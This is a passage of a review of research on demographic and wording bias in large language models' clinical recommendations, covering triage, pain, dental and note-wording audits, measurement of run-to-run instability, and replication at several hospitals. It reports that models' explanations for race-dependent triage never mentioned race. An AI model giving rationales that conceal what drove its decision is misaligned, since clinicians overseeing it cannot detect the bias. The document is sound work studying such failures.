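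The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and no further tests more often for low-income patients.

The size of the effect depended heavily on the question. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, tested nine models using 500 synthetic cases and 23 labels. GPT-4o was 73.3% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment for a homeless patient than for the same patient without a label. On triage, only two models showed significant differences, and these were small. Llama 3.1's urgency scores were 2.7% higher for Black and Native American patients than for the control, and Gemma 2's were 3.0% higher for homeless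 patients.

The best-known figure from the published study also concerns mental health. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times more often for patients labelled LGBTQIA+. This ratio depends on the baseline. The team had two baselines, doctors' judgments and each model's own answers to the unlabelled case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025).

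In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether a team of models would correct its members' bias in triage. They turned the tables of MIMIC-IV-ED into 120 short cases and added a word for race before the patient's sex. Each team was five copies of one model. The copies first answered alone, then read some of the other copies' answers over two rounds of discussion, and a final step merged the five answers into one decision. Five models and four rules for which answers each copy could read made 20 teams, and each team went through all the cases three times.

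In 57 of the 60 runs, the Black version received more urgent triage on average than the White version, and the other three runs showed no gap. The average gap for a team was between 0.019 and 0.069 levels, equivalent to moving two to seven patients in every 100 up by one level. Hispanic and Asian labels also led to more urgent triage than the White label in nearly all teams.

Before any discussion, changing the word for the patient's race altered between 6.2% and 10.6% of decisions, depending on the model. Most changes went in the same direction. Among the decisions that changed with Llama 3.3, the Black version of the patient received the more urgent decision in 99 cases and the White version in 11, a split that random variation would be very unlikely to produce.

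Still, 57 of 60 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because every run used the same 120 patients. One of the Llama teams rated the Black version more urgent in 14 of 360 pairs and the White version more urgent in none. Since each patient appears three times among the 360, those 14 differences could come from as few as five people. Wang and colleagues ran no significance tests and rely on the effect having a consistent direction across models. That consistency makes it likely that the word has a real effect on these cases, but it is weaker evidence of how many patients elsewhere would be affected.

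The researchers also tried to remove the gap. Telling the final step to ignore race changed it by at most about 0.02 levels, and warning every copy about stereotypes made it larger in 17 of the 20 teams. Removing the race word from the case given to every copy necessarily removed the gap, and accuracy stayed about the same. The researchers also had two of the models explain their decisions. None of the 1,983 explanations behind unequal outcomes mentioned race, so a doctor who read them would have had no reason to suspect that it played a part.

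### Pain and dental X-rays

Doctors in the United States have long undertreated pain in Black and Hispanic patients, so pain is an obvious place to look for bias in models. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models, some in several settings, on six cases of their own and 50 from Q-Pain, a public set written by a clinician. Some versions of each case stated the patient's race and sex ("a 38-year-old Black woman"), and others gave only a name, such as Lakisha Washington. The models rated the pain from 0 to 10 and decided about opioids, and the researchers compared the answers for each patient with those for a White man with the same case.

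Of 1,386 comparisons, 25 were significant at the usual 5% level, and none remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons across the whole study. On the Q-Pain cases, no group's average pain rating differed from the White man's by more than 0.17 points. Six differences remained significant after a milder correction within a single model, and all six favoured Black patients. The largest of the six involving opioids was in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning switched on, which offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often.

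The result for opioids is less certain than the one for pain ratings. The reference answer to all 50 Q-Pain cases is to offer an opioid. More than half of the model settings offered one to the White man at least 95% of the time, so they could hardly offer one more often to anyone else. On the six cases written for the study, the data could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

An audit can miss bias if the case contains an answer the model can copy. In a pilot test, the case included the patient's own pain score. Two of the four models copied that score every time, and the other two copied it in most responses. Changing the patient's description could not affect a copied rating, so the main cases left out the patient's score.

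Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, did a similar audit with images. They sent each of 705 dental X-rays to three models with 12 versions of the patient description, for a total of 25,380 requests. Every version described a 42-year-old with private insurance and three weeks of discomfort when chewing. Ten versions combined five race or ethnicity labels with two sexes, one marked both fields as "Not stated", and one left them out.

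Different labels affected each model. GPT-5.4 recommended more invasive treatment for Hispanic patients than for White patients, by 0.052 steps on a five-step scale. Gemini 2.5 Flash did the same for Black patients, by 0.026 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted a worse outlook for Black patients and a better one for Asian patients. All these shifts were less than 0.06 steps, equivalent to moving fewer than six patients in 100 by one step.

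Saravi and colleagues call this "demographic-cue sensitivity" rather than bias because they did not check whether the recommendations were correct. Their caution is justified, since without any label, Gemini gave an impacted tooth as the main diagnosis for 85.1% of the X-rays and Claude for 2.6%. Experts had marked an impacted tooth on 36% of the images, so for about half of all the X-rays, Gemini's main diagnosis was an impacted tooth that the experts had not marked. A small shift in recommendations this unreliable is weak evidence of how a competent system would treat patients.

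### Forced choices

Some audits make the model choose between two groups. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adapted a psychological test of unconscious associations for ten models. In one task, the model had to assign words such as "reliable" and "non-compliant" to either Caucasian or African American patients. ChatGPT-4o almost always assigned the negative words to African American patients. In another task, a model invented profiles of two patients, one Black and one White, and then chose which was more likely to follow medical advice. Across all such decisions, on topics from race to religion, 66.4% followed the stereotype, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased model.

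These tasks show that the models have learned stereotypes. They are weak evidence about decisions on patients, because the models had no medical facts and could not decline to choose. In a different audit, *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked four models to guess a patient's sex from cases that did not reveal it. ChatGPT guessed "female" 70% of the time, but it abstained every time when allowed to.

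The link between associations and decisions is also less clear than Jia and colleagues' summary suggests. They write that stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices, but their odds ratios are below 1, which means stronger associations went with fewer such choices. They suggest that safety training may counteract a stereotype when it is obvious. ChatGPT-4o's word associations about health insurance were heavily biased, but its decisions were slightly biased in the opposite direction.

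Jia and colleagues tried their approach on real patients by changing the demographic labels in case reports from MIMIC-IV. They found discriminatory shifts in ChatGPT-4o's recommendations at a "90% bias rate". The article mentions this check only briefly, among its limitations, and leaves the details to a supplement. In Wang and colleagues' study, which used patients from the same hospital, models changed their triage decision in at most 10.6% of readings. The two rates almost certainly count different things, and the 90% should not be read as the share of patients whom a model would treat unfairly.

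In their own swap test, Tsintsiper and colleagues asked models for the five most likely diagnoses in 50 cases where the patient's sex should not matter at first. The male and female lists differed by at least one diagnosis in 58% to 78% of cases, depending on the model. This criterion is strict, since a single new item in fifth place counts as a difference. The researchers did not compare two lists for the same sex, and the male and female lists overlapped less when they made the models' answers more random, so some of the difference is probably random variation.

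### The wording of the note

Doctors also describe patients differently without mentioning race or sex. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on cases of sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They replaced neutral phrases with ones that doubt, blame or insult the patient. For instance, they changed "still has 10/10 pain" to say that the patient "is insisting" the pain is 10/10. Vital signs and test results stayed the same. Each model then picked one of four treatments. For the patient with sickle cell disease, these ranged from ketorolac, a non-opioid painkiller, to a high dose of the opioid hydromorphone.

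All nine models chose less aggressive care when the note contained such phrases. One sentence shifted their decisions, and more sentences shifted them further. Asking the models to reason at length reduced this effect somewhat, and having them first rewrite the note in neutral language reduced it less.

Some replacements changed more than tone. In one neutral note, the patient has eight to ten pain crises a year and usually needs opioids for them, while in the other version he is "narcotic dependent". A careful reader could take that as a medical finding and choose a lower dose because of it. But decisions also shifted when the team tested doubting phrases alone, which add no such finding.

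Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, added background details to 220 emergency visits from MIMIC and asked GPT-4o mini for the triage level. The details covered 32 traits, such as insurance or living situation, each described in one favourable and one unfavourable sentence. For three quarters of the traits, the two sentences led to significantly different triage levels. Some of the details could matter medically, such as a hospital discharge within the past two weeks, so not all of these shifts are errors. For a few traits, both sentences pushed the level in the same direction, which suggests that the model reacted more to the topic than to whether the description was favourable.

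### Why the audits disagree

The results differ in direction, in size and in the groups affected.

| Audit | Cases | Models | What changed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 1,000 emergency cases, half of them real | 9 | 31 labels | More urgent or invasive care for Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ labels; more scans for high-income patients |
| Wang and colleagues | 120 emergency cases from MIMIC | 5, in 20 teams | Race word | Black version more urgent by 0.02 to 0.07 levels |
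| Young and Matthews | 56 written pain cases | 17 | Race and sex, stated or implied by a name | No difference after correction across the study |
| Saravi and colleagues | 705 dental X-rays | 3 | Race and sex fields | Shifts below 0.06 steps, for different groups in each model |
| Jia and colleagues | Invented people, plus a check on MIMIC | 10 | Choice between two groups | 66% of decisions followed the stereotype |
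| Huang and colleagues | 4 written cases | 9 | Doubting, blaming or insulting phrases | Less aggressive care in all nine models |

Differences between models explain part of this. The dental audit gave three models the same images and text, and each model's answers changed for different groups. But Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, also gave seemingly contradictory results in two audits. It gave Black patients more urgent triage in Wang and colleagues' cases, while in the pain audit it rated Black and White patients almost identically and offered an opioid to every patient in the Q-Pain cases. This difference must come from the task, the cases or the way the researchers asked.

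The task seems to matter most. Using the same models and patients, Omar and colleagues found that changing the patient's label made a large difference to mental health assessments but very little to triage. A label probably has more influence when the case gives little guidance. A case of chest pain gives almost no indication of whether the patient needs a mental health assessment, whereas vital signs and symptoms largely determine how urgent it is.

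An audit's results can also depend on whether the text states the patient's race or only implies it through a name. In the pain audit, all six differences that remained significant after the milder correction appeared when the text stated race. Individual names can also skew results. Gemma 3 seemed to rate White men's pain slightly lower than everyone else's, but most of the difference came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker. If each group had had only one name, the researchers could have mistaken a reaction to that name for racial bias.

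The layout of the form affected GPT-5.4's answers at least as often as the patient's race and sex did. On 78 of the 705 dental X-rays (11%), the model gave a different score for how invasive the treatment should be when the race and sex fields were marked "Not stated" than when they were missing. Filling in those fields with an actual race and sex changed the score in 8.2% of comparisons.

The role of the cases' source is harder to test because the audits differ in many other ways, but it can't be the whole explanation. Young and Matthews describe an earlier study by an unrelated team that gave GPT-4 and Gemini 40 MIMIC cases and found no effect of race or sex on pain ratings or opioids. Wang and colleagues also used MIMIC but found an effect on triage. A triage study with patients from Stanford and Boston found harmful changes for homelessness and psychiatric history but not for race.

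Some of the disagreement lies in how the researchers summarised similar numbers. In the pain audit, with race stated, Black patients' pain ratings were higher than White patients' in 15 of 17 model settings, typically by 0.03 points. *Disparity Laundering* found the same pattern, a very small shift that nearly always favours more care for the Black patient. Young and Matthews tested each difference for significance and reported no significant differences across the study. Wang and colleagues counted how often the shift went the same way and reported a bias that no team could remove. Both descriptions are accurate, although the headlines alone suggest opposite findings.

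### What a swapped word can establish

Changing only the patient's description isolates the cause of a gap in a model's recommendations more cleanly than any comparison of different real patients can, which is a good answer to critics who call the design artificial. In real records, Black and White patients differ in age, illness, insurance and much else, so a gap could have many causes. When two versions of a case are identical except for one word, any systematic difference in the recommendations must come from that word, as Wang and colleagues point out.

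However, this design isolates the effect of the changed word. Real notes about Black and White patients differ in more than a word, and a model may react to those differences even if it ignores the label. Zhang found that White patients in MIMIC were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients with the same triage level, and GPT-4o mini tended to treat arrival by ambulance as a sign of greater urgency. If doctors write doubting phrases more often about some groups, Huang and colleagues' results suggest that models would choose less aggressive care for those groups. A label-swap audit can't detect either problem, because both versions give the same mode of arrival and contain the same phrases.

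Labels also mean different things in different places. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of Chinese models, used 19 cases and varied whether the patient was Han or from an ethnic minority, along with sex, schooling, income and health insurance. An audit built on American racial categories would not cover the ethnic divisions that matter most in China.

Some decisions that change with the patient's description may still be reasonable. It may be sensible to admit a homeless patient whom a doctor would otherwise send home to rest, though a referral that helps one person may insult another. The triage results are harder to judge. Wang and colleagues argue that more urgent care for Black patients is still a harm, since it uses up limited staff time and makes care depend on identity instead of need. But human triage also makes errors, and Zhang cites a study of more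 than five million emergency visits in which Black men were 41% more likely than White women to get too low a priority. A small shift in the other direction could partly offset this, or it could send the wrong patients ahead. Researchers would need data on what happened to the patients afterwards to find out.

Comparing the models with the hospital's own triage doesn't settle the question either. Wang and colleagues did this for 60 of their cases, using the levels Boston nurses had assigned as the reference, and found almost the same accuracy for both versions. But if those nurses had underestimated how urgent some Black patients' cases were, a model that correctly rated those cases as more urgent would be scored as less accurate.

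Much of the evidence from real patients also comes from that one hospital. *Disparity Laundering*, Zhang's study, Jia and colleagues' check and the 40-case pain study all used MIMIC. The size of the gap is especially likely to differ at other hospitals. In Wang and colleagues' audit, the race word changed about one in ten decisions, and it probably matters most for patients on the border between two levels. A hospital with more borderline patients would then see a larger gap from the same model, even if the model reacted to the word in the same way.

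## Repeated runs of the same case

In the triage audit that used MIMIC patients, changing the word for race altered between 6.2% and 10.6% of decisions. Some of those decisions might have changed even if the wording had stayed the same. Researchers estimate how many by running each unchanged case several times, which gives the instability floor.

### Why an unchanged case can get a new answer

Repeated runs of the same case can give different answers, mainly because of random sampling. A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next word, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. If a model gives triage level 2 a probability of 60% and level 3 a probability of 40%, two runs will disagree 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.4 for a 2 then a 3, plus 0.4 × 0.6 for a 3 then a 2). A setting called temperature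 controls how random the draw is, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable word.

Even temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers, because the probabilities can vary slightly between runs. A company with many users processes their requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can affect the order in which the processor adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a different total. With four significant digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001. If two words are almost equally probable, a slight change in their probabilities can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer may change with it.

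In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) used their own machine to send two small models the same clinical questions 20 times at temperature 0. When the machine handled one request at a time, all 20 answers were identical. When it handled other requests at the same time, four of 12 tests produced more than one version of the answer.

Companies also update hosted models without changing the name that users see. If an auditor ran all the Black versions of the cases on Monday and all the White versions on Thursday, an update on Wednesday could look like a racial difference. Running the versions in random order avoids this problem.

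### The FairMedAgent study

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the floor with FairMedAgent, their software for auditing models that take several clinical actions in a row. For each case, the model sets an urgency level, orders tests and receives fixed results. It then decides on admission and intensive care, prescribes drugs and documents the plan. The researchers scored six yes-or-no actions: high urgency, admission, intensive care, any opioid, caution about controlled substances, and referral.

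The researchers wrote 16 cases, ranging from clear to borderline, and ran each one ten times with the same patient description. Ten runs make 45 pairs. If the model admits the patient in three runs and not in the other seven, 3 × 7 = 21 of the 45 pairs disagree, so the floor for that action on that case, meaning the rate of disagreement when nothing in the description changes, is 47%.

The main model, which the researchers' software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, gave different decisions in 374 of 4,320 pairs of repeated runs, or 8.7% (95% confidence interval 5.6% to 11.7%). The rate was 2.2% for intensive care, 2.5% for opioids, 7.5% for referral, 7.6% for high urgency, 14.2% for admission and 17.9% for caution about controlled substances. The last rate may be high partly because the model received no criteria for when caution was needed, so it could have interpreted the question differently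 from run to run. Without that action, the overall rate is 6.8%.

All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and action (16 cases, six actions). The researchers could not find what made the other 21 unstable. In an early test with four cases, the urgency level changed in the cases whose numerical urgency score varied most, as one would expect of patients close to a cutoff. With 16 cases, the pattern reversed. The early test had also given a floor of 13.6%, so a handful of cases is too few for a reliable estimate.

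The researchers ran the same 16 cases on five more models. They also tested the four models on their own machine at temperature 0.

| Model | Floor at default settings | Floor at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (4 billion parameters) | 2.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 6.7% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | – |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 9.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 21.5% | 0% |
| Phi-3 mini (3.8 billion) | 23.7% | 2.7% |

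The models with the lowest and highest floors both have about 4 billion parameters, so size does not explain the ranking. Part of the ranking may come from default settings, which differ between models and which the researchers could not set or record for the two Claude models.

All 16 cases are synthetic, and the researchers chose them by design, so the floors do not estimate how often a model's decisions would vary for a hospital's real patients. The repeated runs also used only one patient description, so the study does not estimate the effect of race, sex or any other trait.

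A small pilot did vary the description, using four cases and the same six actions. Changing a White man with private insurance to a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, altered six of 24 decisions. Repeating the White man's description altered five, so without this control the six changes could have been mistaken for bias. The control was itself flawed because the model had refused one of the original requests and the team had reissued it with extra wording, so the two versions meant to be identical differed when the model prescribed drugs.

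### What temperature 0 and majority voting change

Temperature 0 removed all disagreement in three of the four local models and 89% of it in Phi-3 mini. It was less effective on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that the team ran on another company's servers. With that model, 22 of 960 pairs (2.3%) still disagreed, compared with about 10% at temperature 1.

An audit at temperature 0 can also misrepresent a hospital's system that uses random sampling. Suppose a model recommends an opioid 10% of the time for one description and 40% of the time for another. At temperature 0 it would recommend one for neither, and the fourfold difference would disappear. If the probabilities were 49% and 51%, it would never recommend an opioid for the first description and always recommend one for the second, although the real difference is only two percentage points. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore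 advise auditors to use the hospital's settings.

Another option is to run the model several times and take the majority decision. For the main model, a majority of three runs lowered the floor from 8.7% to 6.3%, and a majority of five lowered it to 5.3%, a reduction of 39% (confidence interval 18% to 64%). For the four local models, voting over five runs removed between 8% and 47% of the floor.

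Voting substantially reduces disagreement between repeated runs only when the model leans strongly one way. If the model admits a patient 90% of the time, two single runs disagree 18% of the time, but two majority votes of five runs each disagree less than 2% of the time. If it admits the patient 40% of the time, voting lowers the disagreement only from 48% to 43%. At exactly 50%, voting makes no difference. Voting also does not make decisions more accurate when the model leans towards the wrong decision.

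### How the floor and the flip rate are related

For a yes-or-no action, a short calculation gives the exact relationship. Let p be the probability that the model takes the action with the first patient description, and q the probability with the second. The decision flips if the model acts with the first description but not the second, or the other way round:

flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

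If both runs use the first description, q equals p and the formula gives that description's floor, 2p(1 − p). The floor for the second description is 2q(1 − q). The average of the two floors is p + q − p² − q². Subtracting this average from the flip rate leaves p² − 2pq + q², which equals (p − q)². Therefore:

flip rate = average of the two floors + (p − q)²

Suppose a model recommends intensive care for a patient 10% of the time with the first description and 20% of the time with the second. The floors are 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.18 and 2 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.32, which average 0.25. The flip rate is this average plus the square of the difference between the two probabilities, or 0.25 + 0.10² = 0.26. The model recommends intensive care twice as often with the second description, yet the flip rate is only one percentage point above the average floor, so an audit that reported these two figures would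 seem to have found no effect.

A model with a flip rate close to the floor may therefore still be biased. A high flip rate can also occur without bias. For example, if a model recommends intensive care half the time whichever description it is given, its decision will flip in 50% of comparisons even though the description has no effect.

Measuring the floor for only one description can also be misleading. In the example, a researcher who measured it only for the second description would get 32%. The flip rate of 26% would be below that floor, even though one description gets intensive care twice as often as the other. To compare a flip rate with a floor, researchers need repeated runs of both descriptions and separate figures for each action.

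### Testing the direction of the changes

A signed paired test avoids much of this difficulty by using the direction of each change. The usual choice for yes-or-no decisions is McNemar's test. Suppose a researcher runs 300 cases once with each description, and the probabilities are 10% and 20% in every case. The expected counts are:

| | Intensive care with second description | No intensive care with second description |
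|---|---|---|
| **Intensive care with first description** | 6 | 24 |
| **No intensive care with first description** | 54 | 216 |

The test ignores the 222 cases where both descriptions led to the same decision. In the other 78, the model chose intensive care only under the second description 54 times and only under the first 24 times. If the description had no effect, each of these 78 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about once in a thousand audits. The researcher would have strong evidence of an effect that raised the flip rate by one percentage point, without needing to measure the floor.

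Audits with more cases are much more likely to detect a shift. With 100 cases instead of 300, the expected split would be 18 to 8, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. In simulations by Bellibatlu and colleagues, a shift of ten percentage points in every case gave a significant result in 15% of audits with 50 cases, 44% of those with 100 and 94% of those with 300.

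The direction of the changes also makes the triage audit with MIMIC patients persuasive. Its flip rates are well within the range of floors in the FairMedAgent study, so they mean little without a floor for the same models and cases. The 99-to-11 split in Llama 3.3's changed decisions is much stronger evidence. An ordinary McNemar test would still overstate the certainty, because it treats every pair as independent and the audit reused the same patients.

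McNemar's test can miss bias that goes in opposite directions for different patients. A model might recommend opioids more often to Black patients with broken bones and less often to Black patients with back pain. In the simulations, when half the cases shifted up by ten points and half shifted down, only 5% of audits with 300 cases gave a significant result.

Finding such opposing effects requires repeated runs of each version. The audit of Chinese models, *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, ran every prompt 25 times, which is still too few to measure a modest effect in a single case. If the probability of a recommendation were 10% for one version and 20% for the other, 25 runs of each would produce about two or three recommendations for the first and five for the second, a difference that could easily be chance. Researchers would have to combine similar cases, such as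 all the patients with broken bones, and ideally choose the groups before seeing the results.

### Repeat tests on real patients and in other audits

Models also give different answers from one run to the next on real patients' records. In *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) tested triage on data covering all 16,107 adult walk-in visits to a German university hospital's emergency department between October 2023 and February 2024. In their repeatability test, the output varied substantially in 23% of cases.

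This 23% is a share of cases, whereas the FairMedAgent floor of 8.7% is a share of pairs of runs. In FairMedAgent, 21 of the 96 combinations of case and action (22%) changed at least once in ten runs of the main model. The two figures are probably close by coincidence, since the German models chose among five urgency levels and the studies defined variation differently. Still, the German result makes it unlikely that instability arises only because cases are invented.

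The German team also compared the models' urgency levels with those nurses had assigned, using weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.75, and only an approach that led the model through the triage rules step by step came near the top of that range. The team concluded that the instructions seemed to matter more than the model's size or design. Agreement was poor, at 0.30 or below, on whether a patient belonged in the emergency department or in an urgent care practice.

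*Same Patient, Different Order* also used real, de-identified records, but had two small models order tests, drugs or referrals in a simulated record system rather than just assign a triage level. There were 50 tasks, each run five times. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama 3.1 placed orders in 43 of the tasks, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. In 26 of them, it placed an order in some runs and none in others. Some differences were technical, such as an order sent to an address that the record system would reject, but in 28 tasks the model changed a code, dose or recorded value.

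In 22 of the 43 tasks, the benchmark graded all five runs the same, almost always as fails, so its score did not reflect the differences between them. Llama 3.1 passed only 18% of runs at that setting. Bellibatlu and colleagues found no task in which a model passed every run while changing the substance of its order. Their results show that weak models fail in different ways from run to run, but not that a more capable model's correct orders would vary.

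The type of decision also affects the floor. Qwen3, which had the lowest floor in FairMedAgent at 2.5%, placed different orders in 29% of pairs of runs at a temperature of 0.7. The team used a more heavily compressed version of Qwen3 for these tasks, but the main reason is probably that an order has many more details that can differ than a yes-or-no action does. The floor on one task is therefore a poor estimate of the floor on another.

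Some audits have checked whether their own results repeat, though not always conclusively. In their 2024 preprint, Omar and colleagues ran each version of a case once per model, at default settings. For the published audit, according to Bellibatlu and colleagues, they also ran 100 cases five times on nine models and found no significant difference between the repetitions on any of the four questions. This suggests that averages are stable, such as how often a model recommends a mental health assessment for homeless patients, but it is much less informative about individual decisions. If a model rates 30 of 100 patients as urgent in each of two runs, the average is unchanged even if ten patients moved out of the urgent group and ten others moved into it. The check supports the audit's main findings reasonably well because they are averages over many cases, but it would not have supported a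 flip rate, which depends on individual decisions.

In *Uncovering bias and variability in how large language models attribute cardiovascular risk*, Chan and Kwek (2025) reported high agreement between runs, but one of their findings depends on very few answers. They asked GPT-4o mini whether men or women were at higher risk, with and without factors such as smoking or depression, and ran each question three times at temperature 0. Adding smoking changed the majority answer from "same" to "male", but each majority was only two runs out of three, so one different answer could have removed the finding. The result for depression is firmer because all three runs agreed both with and without it. The agreement score they highlight, 0.949 out of 1, comes from separate questions that did not ask the model to compare men and women.

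## The same model or test at more than one hospital

To find out whether results from Boston hold elsewhere, some researchers have repeated a bias test on patients from a second hospital. Others have taken a model trained on one hospital's notes and measured its accuracy on another's.

### Stigmatizing details at Stanford and in Boston

In October 2026, Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center published a triage study in *npj Digital Medicine* using emergency records from Stanford Medicine in California and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), the researchers paired patients whose conditions had at first seemed about equally severe, but only one of whom later deteriorated. They then had three open models choose which patient in each pair to prioritize. When the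 clinical information was neutral, all three models picked the patient who deteriorated at rates well above chance.

The team then added one detail to that patient's summary and asked again. They counted the shift as harmful if the model now preferred the other patient. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports 221,556 comparisons across 18 kinds of detail. Unlike most label-swap audits, this study could use what later happened to the patients to judge whether a changed decision was worse.

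Calling the patient a frequent visitor to the emergency department caused harmful shifts with every model at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. Mentioning a psychiatric history had a similar effect, in up to 9.5%. These are the highest percentages in the study, so the effect was usually smaller. Adding the patient's race, language or insurance caused no consistent harm. Some choices may have changed at random, but random changes should have been about as common when the added detail was race or insurance.

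The result for race is compatible with *Disparity Laundering*, in which models gave Black patients slightly more urgent triage. Jarrett's team would not have counted such a shift as harmful, because it would move the deteriorating patient up the queue.

Stigmatizing phrases did more damage than neutral ones in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But the two kinds of phrase differ in content as well as tone, as do some of the phrases in *Artificial Intolerance*. The team compared "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" with "17 visits in the past 12 months", and "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". Someone who injected heroin today is in a different medical state from someone in stable treatment.

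The measure of harm can also mislead, because the researchers added each detail to a patient who did deteriorate. Any detail that lowers a model's estimate of risk therefore counts as harmful, even if it really does go with lower risk. Suppose frequent visitors deteriorate less often than other patients with the same vital signs. A model that ranked them lower would be right more often than not in a real waiting room but would do badly on this test. Hospitals could check this in their own records by comparing how often frequent visitors and similar patients deteriorate.

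Even so, finding the same effect in California and Massachusetts makes it unlikely that the frequent-visitor result is specific to Boston's patients or notes. But both hospitals are large academic hospitals in the United States, and the size of the effects varied a lot between models. Jarrett recommends testing each tool against real patient outcomes before use.

### The patient's sex in Bordeaux and Boston

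In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, a French team (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) ran the same bias test on French records and on English records from the United States. They first trained an open model, Mistral NeMo, to predict the triage level that nurses at Bordeaux University Hospital had assigned. A second model rewrote each record, changing only the patient's sex, and the team compared the predicted levels for the two versions. They then repeated the process on MIMIC-IV, with a model trained on its Boston records.

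| | Bordeaux | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Records tested | 72,444 | 38,216 |
| Predicted level changed with the patient's sex | 8.4% | 28.2% |
| Female version less urgent | 4.8% | 15.2% |
| Female version more urgent | 3.7% | 13.0% |
| Net difference | 1.1 points | 2.2 points |

At both hospitals, the female version was more likely to get the less urgent level, and the confidence intervals (0.9 to 1.3 points in Bordeaux, 1.7 to 2.7 in Boston) exclude zero. The average shift was tiny, at 0.011 levels in Bordeaux and 0.022 in Boston.

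The net difference was twice as large in Boston because the Boston model changed its predictions far more often, in both directions. Its changes were not more skewed against women. When a prediction changed, the female version was rated less urgent in about 56% of cases in Bordeaux and 54% in Boston. One likely reason for the more frequent changes is that the Boston model had learned its task less well. Its agreement with the nurses (weighted kappa) was 0.60, against 0.72 for the Bordeaux model, and a less certain model's predictions change more easily.

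The records also differed, with the Bordeaux text coming from notes that nurses wrote at triage and the MIMIC text from discharge notes, which doctors write after the triage decision. The triage scales measure different things as well. A patient's level on the American scale depends partly on how many tests and treatments staff expect to use, while the French scale is closer to a measure of how soon a doctor should see the patient. For these reasons, Guerra-Adames and colleagues describe the MIMIC analysis as a test of whether their method is portable, not as a clinical replication. The sizes of the results can't be compared, but their agreement in direction still has some value because the datasets were otherwise so different.

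The team also removed patients' sex from the MIMIC records. A model retrained on these records predicted almost the same average level for men and women (the gap fell from 0.033 levels to 0.0005), and it agreed with the nurses no less than before. Nobody has tried this on the Bordeaux records.

A further experiment in Bordeaux tested the effect of changing a patient's sex, which appears both in a field of the record and in the words of the note. Changing both altered 8.4% of predictions, changing only the words altered 18.7%, and changing only the field altered 31.9%. When only the words changed, the model moved patients towards more urgent levels on balance, whether the change was from man to woman or from woman to man. If it had been responding to sex itself, the two changes would have moved patients in opposite directions. The model was probably reacting to the contradiction between the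 field and the words. An audit that changes one word in a real note and leaves the rest alone could produce the same effect.

### Biased wording in New York and Boston notes

Doctors also seem to write more harshly about frequent visitors, which may put these patients at a double disadvantage. In *Identifying and Characterizing Bias at Scale in Clinical Notes*, Apakama, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 search 50,000 emergency notes, one per patient, from the Mount Sinai health system in New York for biased language. This included wording that discredits, labels, judges or stereotypes the patient, such as "patient claimed". GPT-4 flagged 21.0% of notes about people with more than 100 earlier visits and 5.2% of notes about people with three or fewer. The rate was 27.0% for homeless patients and 5.5% for those with housing, and 8.3% for Black patients and 6.0% for White patients. These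 simple comparisons don't adjust for the reason for the visit, which matters because GPT-4 flagged 32.2% of notes on visits for substance use.

Across all patients, GPT-4 flagged 6.5% of the Mount Sinai notes. The team then ran the same search on 500 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV and got 7.4%. The two rates are hard to compare because the Mount Sinai notes were written in 2023 by emergency department doctors and nurses, while the MIMIC notes are older and describe whole hospital stays. GPT-4 flagged only 37 of the 500 summaries, so the MIMIC rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 10%. The more important question is whether the Boston doctors who wrote the MIMIC notes write differently about Black or homeless patients. The sample is too small to answer that, and the team compared groups only at Mount Sinai.

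GPT-4's own errors are larger than the gap between the hospitals. Two reviewers checked 200 of the New York notes, half flagged and half not. The published accuracy figures imply that they agreed with GPT-4 on 84 of the 100 flagged notes and found biased language in 4 of the 100 others. Four in 100 sounds negligible, but unflagged notes make up 93.5% of the total. The real rate of biased notes would then be

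0.065 × 0.84 + 0.935 × 0.04 = 0.092

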